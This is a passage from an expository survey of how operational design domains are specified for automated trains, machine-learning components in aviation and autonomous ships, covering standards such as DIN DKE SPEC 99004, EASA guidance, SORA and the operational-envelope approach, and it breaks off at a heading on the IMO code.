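Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon group connectivity with weather, as ISO does, but include much more under it. A maker has to name the train control system, such as the European Train Control System (ETCS), or state that there is none. Connectivity also covers voice communication with staff, the railways' own mobile radio network and positioning by balises, which are transponders fixed to the track.

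Train control also appears under scenery, as a type of zone. This makes some sense, because the equipment stays with the line while the radio link can drop out. But a maker who limits a system to ETCS lines under one entry has to remember to do the same under the other, and the taxonomy gives no way to resolve a conflict between the two.

The traffic classes divide other users into vulnerable people, animals, rail vehicles and road vehicles. The attributes of other trains include their length, speed and direction, and whether they are on the same track. The subject vehicle needs more description than a car does. A shunting locomotive may run alone or pull a string of wagons, whose brakes may or may not be working. Its stopping distance can therefore change with every job, which an ODD describing only the locomotive would not capture.

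### The fourth class

Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon put the six required operating tasks in a fourth top-level class, "operational conditions". The class also covers the scope of operation: driving trains, shunting, passenger traffic and freight. A maker can then limit a system by the work it does as well as by place and weather. For example, a system might drive and monitor passenger trains but leave boarding to an attendant.

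Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon wrote the taxonomy for ordinary railways with steel wheels on steel rails, starting with Germany. They expect other European railways to need only additions and finer detail. The taxonomy excludes funiculars, rack railways, monorails, magnetic levitation and trains on rubber tyres. A tram that shares a street with cars needs both the road and rail taxonomies, because the rail one doesn't cover the road. They present the framework as a basis for a future standard.

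### The German specification

DIN's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (DIN DKE SPEC 99004, 2025) keeps ISO's three top classes. It is based on work from safe.trAIn, a research project on regional trains that would run at GoA 4 on open lines and use machine learning to detect obstacles. Weiß and colleagues report that the Fraunhofer research institutes built the project's taxonomy from earlier work on cars and refined it in workshops with the engineers who would use it. Fraunhofer then chaired the group that turned it into a specification.

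DIN (2024) lists Siemens, Deutsche Bahn, the testing company TÜV Rheinland and the French institute Railenium among the group's members. DIN's procedure requires only three organisations, which need not represent different interests, and the group planned no draft for public comment. The specification is therefore a faster and narrower agreement than a full standard, much as PAS 1883 was for road vehicles. Fraunhofer has since presented it to other standards groups for possible European or international use.

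The specification defines an ODD for an AI system where ISO defines one for a driving system. In the wording that Fraunhofer IKS quotes, the operating conditions include "all entities relevant for the AI system". This lets the same taxonomy describe systems that don't drive. DIN includes three worked examples:

- obstacle detection for an automated driving system
- visual inspection for automated train maintenance
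- remote driving, with a focus on sound

The last example shows how much the relevant conditions depend on the system. A driver in the cab can hear a warning horn or a grinding wheel, but a remote driver hears only what the microphones pick up. Background noise could therefore limit the service, just as fog could by obscuring a camera's view.

The document covers the life cycle of an ODD in nearly as much detail as the taxonomy. Developers begin with an operational concept, define the system and its context, analyse the risks and write the system requirements. In the fifth phase, they work on the ODD's attributes and on reducing the ODD. They then write the software and hardware requirements before moving on to design, which includes balancing the data and planning how to test, deploy, operate and monitor the system. The remaining phases are validation, deployment, and operation with monitoring.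 ISO 34503 gives a taxonomy and a format but no monitoring requirements, so this document gives a rail company more help with what to do after it has written the ODD.

It may need that help most when conditions change. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), from the train maker Alstom, point out in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that engineers can already detect when new data differ from the data that trained a model. Responding is harder, because retraining the model can also mean changing the ODD, which takes time and money. They also state that railways so far use AI only where safety does not depend on it. If so, no safety-critical AI function has yet entered service through the life cycle.

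DIN also set out to show which parts of the taxonomy could be modular or reusable. Fraunhofer IKS's *Railway AI Systems* describes a software tool that builds taxonomies from reusable layers. One layer describes people, another describes buildings, and a layer for the particular use combines them and adds its own attributes. A tram and a station robot could share the layer on people, but a bus would have no use for one on railway sleepers. Weiß and colleagues used the tool to produce and update working drafts of the specification.

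The DIN specification contains no ODDs for particular routes and no method for assessing an ODD. It doesn't cover assistance systems or automated systems in general, and it sets no requirements for the ODD of a safety function, such as detecting people in a hazardous area. This last exclusion is awkward next to an example about obstacle detection, since people are the most important obstacles to detect. A manufacturer can use the taxonomy to describe where people may appear, but has to look elsewhere for requirements on how well the system must detect them.

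### Other structures for rail

Chinese researchers had divided a rail ODD quite differently four years earlier. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of ATO System Operation Scenarios Based on UPPAAL*, started from the American taxonomy of 2018 and wrote an ODD for automatic operation on high-speed lines, with six dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| Railway infrastructure | Curves, gradients, power supply, rail grip |
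| Related system members | The train, on-board and ground equipment |
| Information transmission | Links between train and ground |
| Operating area | In a station or between stations |
| Operating environment | Wind, rain, snow, temperature, humidity |
| Operational constraints | Response times, stopping accuracy |

The limits include a top speed of 350 km/h and gradients that should generally not exceed 20 metres per kilometre, or 30 in difficult terrain. The taxonomy has no separate dimension for other traffic, which is reasonable for a protected high-speed line but would not suit a shunting yard.

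This structure handles passenger boarding without a class for tasks. In the worked example, the train protection system confirms that the train has stopped and permits the doors to open. The automatic system or the driver opens them, depending on the mode, and the automatic system sends a ground server the command to open the platform doors. The server checks that the train has stopped properly and passes the command on. If no confirmation arrives in time, the system treats the operation as failed. Meng and colleagues map each of these steps to the equipment, links and time limits in the ODD, and they modelled the exchange in software that checks timed processes. This mapping is precise but ties the ODD to one technical design, so a supplier with a different ground server would need a different ODD for the same line and weather.

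Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*, place the ODD within a broader "operational design condition" that also includes the capabilities of the system and of the people who work with it. They argue that a train can be dangerous even within its ODD, for instance when its sensors misread a scene or staff misunderstand what the system will do.

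Both the ODD and the wider concept are developed along the life cycle in EN 50126, the European standard for railway reliability and safety. For each hazard, engineers estimate the risk under the stated conditions. If the risk is acceptable, those conditions can go into the ODD. If it remains unacceptable after safeguards, the conditions go into a "sub-ODD" for further work on the subsystems, and the combined sub-ODDs then restrict the whole system. Engineers also have to check the components against the system's ODD. If the train's ODD includes rain, for example, every component has to meet its failure target in that rain.

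The procedure for the ODD is useful whatever taxonomy a company chooses. The wider concept is less convincing as a specification, because its sample taxonomy of capabilities consists largely of failures, such as misjudgement, drowsiness and false recognition. Engineers need to analyse these failures, but a maker can't usefully define a train's operating conditions as those in which it makes no misjudgements. Louhichi and Sassi had Draisy, a light train for rural France, in mind, but they left a full taxonomy of capabilities and a trial on a real railway for later work.

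Other researchers doubt that railways should start from an ODD at all. *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025) proposes an "operational domain model" that would list operation in rain and operation in the dark as separate requirements, without listing every combination. This keeps the number of cases from multiplying with each new attribute. But problems often arise from combinations, as when wet rails reflect a train's headlights at night. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon don't list weather combinations either, though they tell developers to consider and test them.

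### Three classes or four

Suppose two suppliers each offer a driverless system for the same branch line, and both systems can handle its track, weather and traffic. One system leaves the doors to an attendant, while the other supervises boarding itself. Their ODDs could be identical if they used only the three classes, but adding the fourth would make them differ in one line, where the operator would see that one system still needs staff on every train.

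Under the German specification, this information can go in the operational concept and the system definition, which are both part of the life cycle. The operator would find the difference there if it received those documents as well as the ODD. Keeping three classes also makes it easier to compare a rail ODD with a road one and to reuse parts of either.

A stronger reason to hesitate over the fourth class is that a task is not a condition. Rain falls whatever the train is built to do, but diagnosing a fault is something the system does. WMG excludes behaviour from the road-vehicle ODD for much the same reason. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon are not quite consistent here, since they state that an ODD contains no functional requirements but include "requirements from communicative and monitoring tasks" in their definition.

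The two halves of their fourth class should be treated differently. Shunting and train running are different conditions, with different speeds and route protection, and they differ in whether a wagon ahead is an obstacle or the destination. A system can check which one applies and not start if it is the wrong one. That attribute could fit under the subject vehicle without a new class. The six tasks would be clearer in a list beside the ODD that names who performs each one, similar to shipping's operational envelope. The list would also show where responsibility is undecided. In the mainline scheme that Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon use, three of the ten tasks still had no settled division of responsibility at GoA 4.

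## How aviation specifies operating conditions

Aviation engineers specified operating conditions long before the term ODD existed. Manufacturers publish the speeds and altitudes at which an aircraft may fly, and drone operators often have to describe a flight to the authorities beforehand. The term entered aviation with machine learning, and European regulators gave it a narrower meaning than it has for road vehicles. They use "ODD" for the operating conditions of a single machine-learning component and "operational domain" for those of the larger system that contains it.

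### What aviation already had

The flight envelope is the set of combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft may fly. Separate limits would not be enough, because the safe speed changes with height. A wing's lift depends on the density of the air and the square of the speed, so the lowest speed at which it can hold the aircraft up in level flight is:

V = √(2W / ρSC)

Here W is the aircraft's weight, ρ the density of the air, S the area of the wing and C the highest lift coefficient its shape can produce. At 35,000 feet the air is about 31% as dense as at sea level, which raises the stall speed V by a factor of about 1.8. An aircraft that stalls at 60 metres per second near the ground would stall at about 108 metres per second at that altitude. If its makers gave a minimum speed of 60 metres per second and a maximum altitude of 35,000 feet as separate limits, they would permit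 a flight that ends in a stall. Road ODDs have the same problem when they limit top speed and rain separately.

The rules for large aeroplanes also require makers to identify the operating and environmental conditions. Under guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cites, foreseeable conditions include normal, non-normal and emergency conditions. The makers of a road shuttle can exclude heavy hail and have the shuttle stop when hail starts, but an airliner has to keep flying, so its makers must design for hail and other conditions in which nobody would choose to fly.

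A concept of operations describes who will use a system, what for and how. EASA asks applicants to list the users, their goals and tasks, the division of tasks between people and the system, and the operating conditions. It also asks for operational scenarios, each a sequence of actions that follows a triggering event, including some in which the system does not perform as expected. The document therefore covers the division of tasks and the operating conditions under separate headings. This arrangement would also suit the six railway tasks that Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon include in the ODD.

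Drones brought a method for assessing single operations. In Europe, flights that are too risky for the basic drone rules but don't need full certification fall into a "specific" category. Their operators usually assess them with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed. In outline, the operator takes these steps:

1. Describe the flight, including the airspace it will use, a margin in case the drone strays, and a buffer on the ground.
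2. Score the risk to people below, based on the drone's size and speed and how many people are there.
3. Score the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft, based on the kind of airspace.
4. Lower either score where there are good grounds, such as a parachute or a route that avoids busy airspace.
5. Combine the two scores into one of six assurance levels. A higher level demands stronger evidence that the operator meets a list of safety objectives.

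One of SORA's objectives is close to an ODD, because it requires the operator to define measurable environmental conditions for safe flight and keep to them. But much of SORA depends on where the drone flies. The same drone has a higher ground risk over a town than over farmland. In road terms, SORA mostly assesses the target operational domain, while the flight envelope is closer to an ODD.

### A set of conditions for each layer

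Aviation engineers divide a product into layers, from the whole system through its subsystems to single items of hardware or software, and allocate each requirement to the layers that must meet it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) treats operating conditions the same way. It defines the operational domain (OD) as a specification of all foreseeable conditions in which the finished product must fulfil its missions. Engineers then allocate all or part of the OD to each lower layer, which gives each of those layers its own ODD.

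Machine learning adds a layer that EASA calls an "AI/ML constituent", a component containing one or more trained models and the ordinary software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. The component has an ODD, and each model inside it can have a smaller one.

EASA set out its own definitions in March 2024, in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning. It took the wording of its ODD from SAE J3016 but applied it to the component. Its OD uses almost the same words for the system as a whole, so the two abbreviations mean different things in the two sectors:

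| Term | Road vehicles (ISO) | Aviation (EASA) |
|---|---|---|
| OD | Any set of operating conditions, tied to no system | The conditions for which makers design an AI-based system |
| ODD | The conditions for which makers design a driving system or feature | The conditions for which makers design one machine-learning component |

EASA's operational domain (OD) is roughly what a car maker calls an operational design domain (ODD). Readers should check which layer the conditions belong to before comparing numbers in documents from the two sectors.

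EASA wanted the second level because conditions for a whole system are not detailed enough for choosing training data. Suppose a drone uses a camera and a trained model to check that its landing site is clear. The system's OD might include daylight, light rain and wind up to a certain speed. The model's input is an image, so its ODD also needs limits for brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. These are among EASA's examples of extra parameters. Applicants have to trace the component's parameters back to those of the OD where a link exists. In the drone example, rain might lower the contrast and wind might add blur.

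The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's. If the model performs badly in rain, its makers can exclude rain from the component's ODD and leave the landing check to another sensor, or to a person, when it rains. EASA also allows wider ranges in exceptional cases, if they improve the model. For example, the makers might train the landing model on images slightly darker than any the drone will capture while landing, so that the model performs better at dusk.

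EASA's definition includes each parameter's range and, unlike SAE's, its distribution. If the ODD for the landing camera ran from full sun to dusk, a data set with one dusk image in ten thousand would span that range, but a model trained on it would learn very little about dusk. If the ODD also states how often each light level occurs, the makers can check whether the data match.

Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as temperature, wind and dust, are external to the product, while operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch, are internal to it. System health parameters specify whether the system must work only when everything is in order, or also with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. ISO leaves most conditions inside a road vehicle to an annex, but an aircraft can't stop when a part fails, so there is a stronger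 case for including faults in its ODD.

### A take-off example

Kaakai and colleagues demonstrate the allocation with a flight envelope. The envelope of the whole aircraft is its OD, in terms of altitude and Mach number, which is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound. Engineers then allocate the take-off part of the envelope to a component that uses machine learning. This produces three overlapping regions:

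| Region | Mach number | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| Component's ODD, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Component's ODD, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 |
| Model's ODD | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 |

The specified and operated regions differ because heavy aircraft, such as freighters, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the makers excluded these aircraft deliberately, or they missed a requirement and will discover the omission in service. The model's ODD starts at sea level because the makers had too little data on take-offs from airfields below sea level. The component must still handle those take-offs, so its ordinary software must stop their inputs from reaching the model and can pass them to another function.

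The ranges in the table are slightly too wide, because each region excludes the combinations of Mach number and altitude in one corner. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would be standing on a runway at that height, and no airport is that high.

Kaakai and colleagues then classify the data that the model might meet. The examples here all relate to the model's ODD:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
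|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, inside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Two or more parameters at their limits, outside the ODD | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Data outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
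| Inlier | Wrong data that fall inside by mistake | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, from a true altitude of 20,000 ft |
| Novelty | Data that look normal only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The same operating point can fall into different categories at the model and component layers. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model, whose ODD ends at sea level, but nominal for the component, whose ODD extends down to −1,300 feet. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component. A test report that mentions outliers is therefore incomplete unless it names the layer.

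The definitions are still inconsistent. The formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at its limit, which would make every edge case a corner case too. The worked examples require two or more, and the table follows them. EASA defines an edge case as a situation in which some parameter has a rare value, wherever that value lies in the range. Few airfields are 1,200 feet below sea level, so a take-off from one would be an edge case for EASA. For the component that Kaakai and colleagues describe, it would be nominal, because the limit is 1,300 feet below sea level. Two suppliers could therefore both report that they had tested the edge cases when they had tested different things.

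### Errors that look normal

Outliers are the easier kind of bad data to detect, because the system can compare each value with a limit. They can also show that the ODD is too small, as with the freighters, so Kaakai and colleagues want engineers to analyse outliers recorded in service and update the ODD where necessary.

An inlier passes the comparison. In the example, a scaling error during data preparation turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, which is a valid altitude for take-off, so the model responds as if the aircraft were low. Kaakai and colleagues recommend cross-checking dissimilar inputs because a second, independent source of altitude would expose the mismatch.

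Novelty is harder to detect because the input looks normal. The makers specified the ODD by altitude and speed alone, so they ignored air temperature or assumed it would stay as it was when they collected the data. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number than it did in training. In the example, the model gives the response for Mach 0.225 when the right one is for Mach 0.3. Those figures are only schematic, since at a constant airspeed the air at 14,000 feet would have to be at about 190°C to cause such a drop. Air 30°C warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 to about 0.284. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the function.

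Kaakai and colleagues doubt that a monitor in the aircraft can detect novelties. They argue that if it could detect a feature missing from the ODD, the makers would already have made that feature a parameter. This is convincing for a model that receives two numbers. But a camera image carries far more information than the ODD lists, so a monitor might detect that an image is unfamiliar even when every listed parameter is within its range. In both cases, the main defence is to look harder for missing parameters during development. Limits on the model's output can also prevent some of the worst effects.

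In the safety analysis, engineers then ask of each category whether the model was trained on such data, what could go wrong, what the requirement should be, and whether to fix the problem in the training process or in the system design. For example, the makers may know from testing that a model does badly on particular inputs. If those exact inputs can recur in flight, the system can detect them and switch to another function.

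Kaakai and colleagues report that practitioners are applying this approach beyond flight envelopes, to collision avoidance, safe flight termination and the spacing of aircraft approaching an airport. They noted that practitioners still had no rigorous process for developing a component's ODD or verifying that tests cover it, and that aviation's existing standards did not provide one.

### Why aviation did not take over the road standards

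Kaakai and colleagues knew the road standards, including PAS 1883, the draft of ISO 34503 and UL 4600. They give four reasons why aviation cannot apply them directly to safety-critical products:

- Regulators in the two sectors work differently.
- Aviation standards have to be compatible with aviation regulations, and regulators have to accept the argument that they are.
- Aviation demands stricter assurance.
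- New guidance has to fit the engineering practices that aviation already recommends, such as those for safety assessment and system development.

All four concern regulation, evidence and procedure rather than the operating conditions themselves. They are good reasons for a separate aviation standard, because an authority that certifies airliners won't accept a component on the basis of a road-vehicle process. But aviation can still borrow the vocabulary or the format, since conditions such as rainfall can be measured in the same units on a runway as on a road.

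*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, argues that EASA makes the operational domain (OD) and operational design domain (ODD) central but gives developers no further guidance on defining them. It offers a tabular language for writing both. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, Werner (2025) based such a table on ISO 34503, the ODD standard for road vehicles.

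Kaakai and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between their "data-centric" approach and a "scenario-based" one on the roads. On the roads, ISO 34503 lists attributes and ranges and keeps scenarios separate, and in aviation, EASA's concept of operations includes scenarios. Their work is more distinctive in defining the ODD for each layer and in providing for data errors and unforeseen parameters.

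Car makers could use both ideas. In *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe bases a formal description of ODDs on EASA's objectives and applies it to emergency braking, the detection of free road space, and drones. Rabe describes an ODD as a set of scenarios and links each scenario to the data points that match it, which exposes scenarios with too few data. The work is a doctoral project, and tests on well-known driving data sets are still to come.

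### European rules in late 2026

EASA's concept papers are guidance for early applicants. EASA published its first proposal to turn this guidance into rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not include the second proposal at the end of May, and a summary that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific authorities in September mentions only the first.

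The same summary calls for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It also suggests that authorities ask applicants what the boundaries of that domain are and what the system should not be used for. The second question is worth asking separately because an applicant can describe the intended use accurately without mentioning a tempting misuse.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The second issue covered systems that assist people or work alongside them. The third adds advanced automation, which a person supervises remotely or not at all, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An aircraft with no pilot on board to notice worsening weather depends more on how well its makers described the operating conditions.

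EASA expects the parameters of a component's ODD to come from industry standards, so applicants depend on a document that has not yet been finalized.

### The joint standard

ARP6983/ED-324 is a standard for developing aviation systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, has been working on it, and the 2023 work on ODDs came out of that committee. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), set out what the first issue would cover. It would apply to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems, but only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It would not cover information security or human factors.

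The standard is behind schedule. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and left the committee with about 1,800 comments to address. That August, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the standard is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Companion documents on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA was worried the standard would not be ready in time for its rulemaking. EASA had to publish its first proposal without the standard.

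Both EASA and the committee also restrict how critical a component can be. Aviation grades the development of airborne functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft standard covers nothing more critical than level C, and EASA's 2024 guidance also excluded levels A and B at first. For air traffic systems, which use other scales, the draft would allow ground software one level above the highest that EASA was prepared to accept. These restrictions apply however precise the ODD is, so a landing model with well-defined limits is still unacceptable if its failure could destroy the aircraft.

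The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has a different reservation, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. It thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence about the model's properties, including its precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. The FAA classes what the model does with inputs inside the ODD as intended behaviour, and what it does with inputs outside the ODD as unintended.

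The FAA has also handled a real case, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins Aerospace built it to replace an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its ODD, the training data and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could meet the existing rules. The function is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the case is weak evidence about more critical uses. But it shows that a regulator can work with a component's ODD before a common standard exists.

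### A British taxonomy for the whole aircraft

BSI's *Operational design domain taxonomy for a future flight aircraft system* (2024), known as BSI Flex 1904, covers aircraft that fly with some degree of automation or under remote control. The crew may be in several places, and the aircraft may be out of their sight. BSI developed the taxonomy in a programme for new kinds of aircraft, with funding from UK Research and Innovation, a public body. It published the first version in September 2024 and a full update in March 2025.

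The taxonomy is based on PAS 1883, BSI's road taxonomy, and uses the same three categories of attributes: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. These adapt fairly easily to aviation. For a delivery drone, scenery would include landing sites, masts, buildings and the class of airspace. Environmental conditions would include wind, icing, visibility and the quality of radio links. Dynamic elements would include other aircraft, birds and the drone's own speed.

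BSI Flex 1904 applies only to UK airspace. A drone maker could reuse most of a description of wind and rain in France, but would have to check anything that depends on national airspace rules. BSI also leaves out four matters:

- how to create an ODD
- how to assure its safety
- take-offs and landings on ships and offshore platforms
- how the ODD relates to operational considerations, operating scenarios and the aircraft's capabilities

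The first two exclusions are normal for a taxonomy, and the road standards leave similar gaps. The last is more serious because it leaves out the step that EASA and the joint committee consider most important. BSI provides terms for stating that a drone can fly in light rain, but does not cover how to derive that limit from what the drone's camera and software can do.

The two approaches serve different readers. A hospital choosing a drone to carry blood samples could compare two makers' limits for wind, rain and landing sites if both used BSI's terms, but it would have no use for a limit on image contrast. The engineers who train the landing model need the contrast limit, and they can't tell from "light rain" which images to collect.

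A drone maker could write the whole aircraft's operating conditions in BSI's terms and then derive each component's ODD from them, as EASA requires. But EASA doesn't prescribe how to derive them, and BSI excludes that step. For the landing camera, someone has to measure how much contrast the image loses in rain of 2.5 mm per hour, both at dusk and at noon. The result applies only to that camera, behind that lens cover, at that height. Another drone with the same limits for the whole aircraft could need quite different limits for its camera.

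## Ships and the operational envelope

A ship's automation usually works with people, on board or ashore, and the division of work can change several times in one voyage. A list of the conditions under which the automation works doesn't specify who must act when traffic builds up outside a port. Researchers at SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian institute, therefore proposed an "operational envelope", which describes the conditions and assigns the tasks. Other researchers kept the ODD and adapted its taxonomy to the sea. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted a code that uses both terms.

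### Why people stay involved

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, expect people and automation to share control of most autonomous ships. A large ship costs far more than a car and can do far more damage, so it is worth paying someone ashore to supervise it. Merchant ships are also slow and have room to manoeuvre, which gives that person time to understand a situation and step in. Software can model wind, visibility and rocks, but it can't predict what the person steering another ship will do.

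Rødseth (2022), in *Who will be first*, compares a car that detects obstacles at 50 metres and has 2 seconds to react with a ship that detects them at 6,000 metres and has 12 minutes. These figures correspond to speeds of about 90 km/h for the car and 16 knots for the ship. Only the ship has time for a useful call to a control centre.

Rødseth and colleagues also wanted to make approvals easier to transfer. They compared guidelines from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five classification societies, which check ships against technical rules. All but one of the six required approval to be based partly on the ship's geographical area. An owner who moved a ship to another fjord, or sold it, might therefore have to repeat much of the approval process.

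### States, tasks and response times

The envelope has two parts. The state space contains every combination of conditions in which the ship system may operate, both outside the ship, such as wind and traffic, and inside it, such as the state of the engine and sensors. The function mapping assigns each function, such as navigation or cargo handling, to people, automation or both, and the assignment can vary across the state space.

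For each function, the designer divides the state space into regions that cover all of it and don't overlap, so every state has exactly one assignment. The formula that Rødseth and colleagues give for this is too weak, because it only rules out states that lie in all the regions at once. With three regions, two could still overlap, leaving conflicting instructions for the states they share. Rødseth and colleagues make clear in their text that no two regions should overlap, so a designer should check every pair.

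The assignment also depends on two times, here called D and R. D, the response deadline, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. R, the maximum response time, is the longest an operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator may leave the controls safely only if:

D > R

Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough values for R of one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. Each function has its own D, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If the automation could navigate alone for 30 minutes but manage the engine for only 10, at least one crew member would have to stay awake.

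The automation must also be able to calculate D. If it can keep control for a while but can't calculate how long, the operator must stay close and judge when it is safe to leave. Rødseth and colleagues call this "operator assisted" control, and use "autonomous control" for when the system can give a warning in time.

### From Orkanger to Trondheim

Rødseth and colleagues apply the envelope to a cargo voyage between two Norwegian ports, Orkanger and Trondheim. They divide the outward voyage into ten legs and port operations, and the return voyage into another ten. Many of these 20 operations are similar, so they group them into six general cases, such as transit through sheltered water. Assigning three functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation) across the six cases takes eight mappings. One mapping covers energy production for the whole voyage, but navigation needs several.

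In sheltered water with normal traffic, the automation navigates. In dense traffic, an operator ashore takes over, under the same mapping that applies in port. The change works as follows:

1. The operator hands control to the automation, which navigates.
2. If the traffic becomes too dense, the automation asks the operator to intervene.
3. The automation keeps control while it waits.
4. If D runs out before the operator takes over, the ship enters a minimal risk condition, such as stopping and holding its position.

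Dense traffic is a limit for the automation, but it lies inside the envelope because the operator can handle it. The ship leaves the envelope only when neither the automation nor a person can keep control. Rødseth and colleagues avoid calling the resulting condition safe, because a ship at sea with its engine stopped may still be in danger. They give a maximum wave height of two metres and daylight-only operation as examples of limits that apply whoever is in control.

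To move the ship to another area, its owner would show that each new case falls within one of the six approved cases. The new state space is then a subset of the old one, so the existing assignments still apply. This reasoning is sound, but it covers only the variables the designers included. If they measured traffic by the number of ships, a fjord full of kayaks might pass the check. Aviation has the same problem with novelties, which are inputs that look normal because the ODD lacks a parameter for what makes them unusual.

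### An eight-hour bridge without a watch

Ugé and Hochgeschurz, in *Learning to Swim* (2021), kept the term ODD. They wrote a preliminary one for B ZERO, a German project to let a crewed ship sail for eight hours with nobody on watch on the bridge. They reviewed the literature, then sent a questionnaire to six project partners, four of them with nautical experience, and held two workshops. They identified 15 factors and specified how a human must react when each reaches a critical value. In a "watch takeover", the officer must take control at once. In an "evaluation", the officer comes to the bridge and may leave the automation in control.

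| Factor | Critical value | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Force 8 or more | Takeover |
| Water under the keel | 50 m or less | Takeover |
| Area unsuitable for automation | 12 minutes away or less | Takeover |
| Key system, such as radar or steering gear | Failure | Takeover |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Evaluation |
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Evaluation |
| Pitch angle | 25° or more | Evaluation |
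| Ship that must give way to this one | Will pass within 1.5 nautical miles in 15 minutes or less | Evaluation |
| Ship that this one must give way to | Will pass within 1.5 nautical miles in 12 minutes or less | Evaluation |

The automation calls the officer three minutes earlier when the other ship has to give way, presumably because the outcome then depends on what that ship does. Some other values are harder to explain. The minimum of 50 metres under the keel would exclude most of the southern North Sea. The pitch and roll limits also look swapped, since large ships pitch much less than they roll. Ugé and Hochgeschurz had not yet defined heavy traffic or tested the ODD in practice, and they acknowledge that its limits reflect human abilities more than the system's.

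Some conditions are hard for the automation to judge, so the officers label parts of the route before departure. The automation may not navigate in shallow water, dangerous areas, areas where the officers expect bad weather, or areas where a shore service manages traffic.

The master can also adjust the measurable limits to suit the ship and crew. That makes sense for roll, which affects a small ship differently from a large one. But if a master can raise a limit beyond what the makers tested, the ODD no longer describes the conditions they designed the system for. The makers could avoid this by fixing an outer limit and letting the master set only stricter ones.

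Ugé and Hochgeschurz also use the limits to grade a ship's autonomy. They score six features, including crewing, sea area and traffic, from 1 to 5, plot the scores on the spokes of a radar chart and measure the area of the resulting shape. The grade cannot replace the limits themselves, because the area hides which features are restricted, as they concede, and also depends on the order of the spokes. With three scores of 5 and three of 1, the area is about twice as large when the high scores are adjacent as when they alternate with the low ones, which is enough to move a ship from "conditional" to "high" autonomy.

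### Adding hazard analysis

Other maritime researchers have started from the road taxonomy. In a 2023 master's thesis, Huseynzade built a maritime ODD taxonomy from PAS 1883 and OpenODD, a machine-readable format for ODDs. Nakashima and colleagues developed their own taxonomy for autonomous ships and combined ODD concepts with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026).

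In STPA, engineers draw the people and machines that control a system, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. They then work out when it would be dangerous to omit each command, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon, and look for the causes. Accidents can happen even when every part works. For example, a remote operator and the automation might each make a sensible course change, and the two changes might cancel each other out.

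An ODD helps because the danger of a command depends on the conditions. Turning to starboard is safe in open water but dangerous when a ferry is on that side. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) concludes that combining STPA with ODD definitions identifies systemic risks more rigorously. STPA doesn't need a large accident record, so it also suits a field with few autonomous ships.

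The combination partly answers the Norwegian objection, since the hazard analysis has to specify who gives each command. But an operator who received only the taxonomy wouldn't see this information.

### The IMO code

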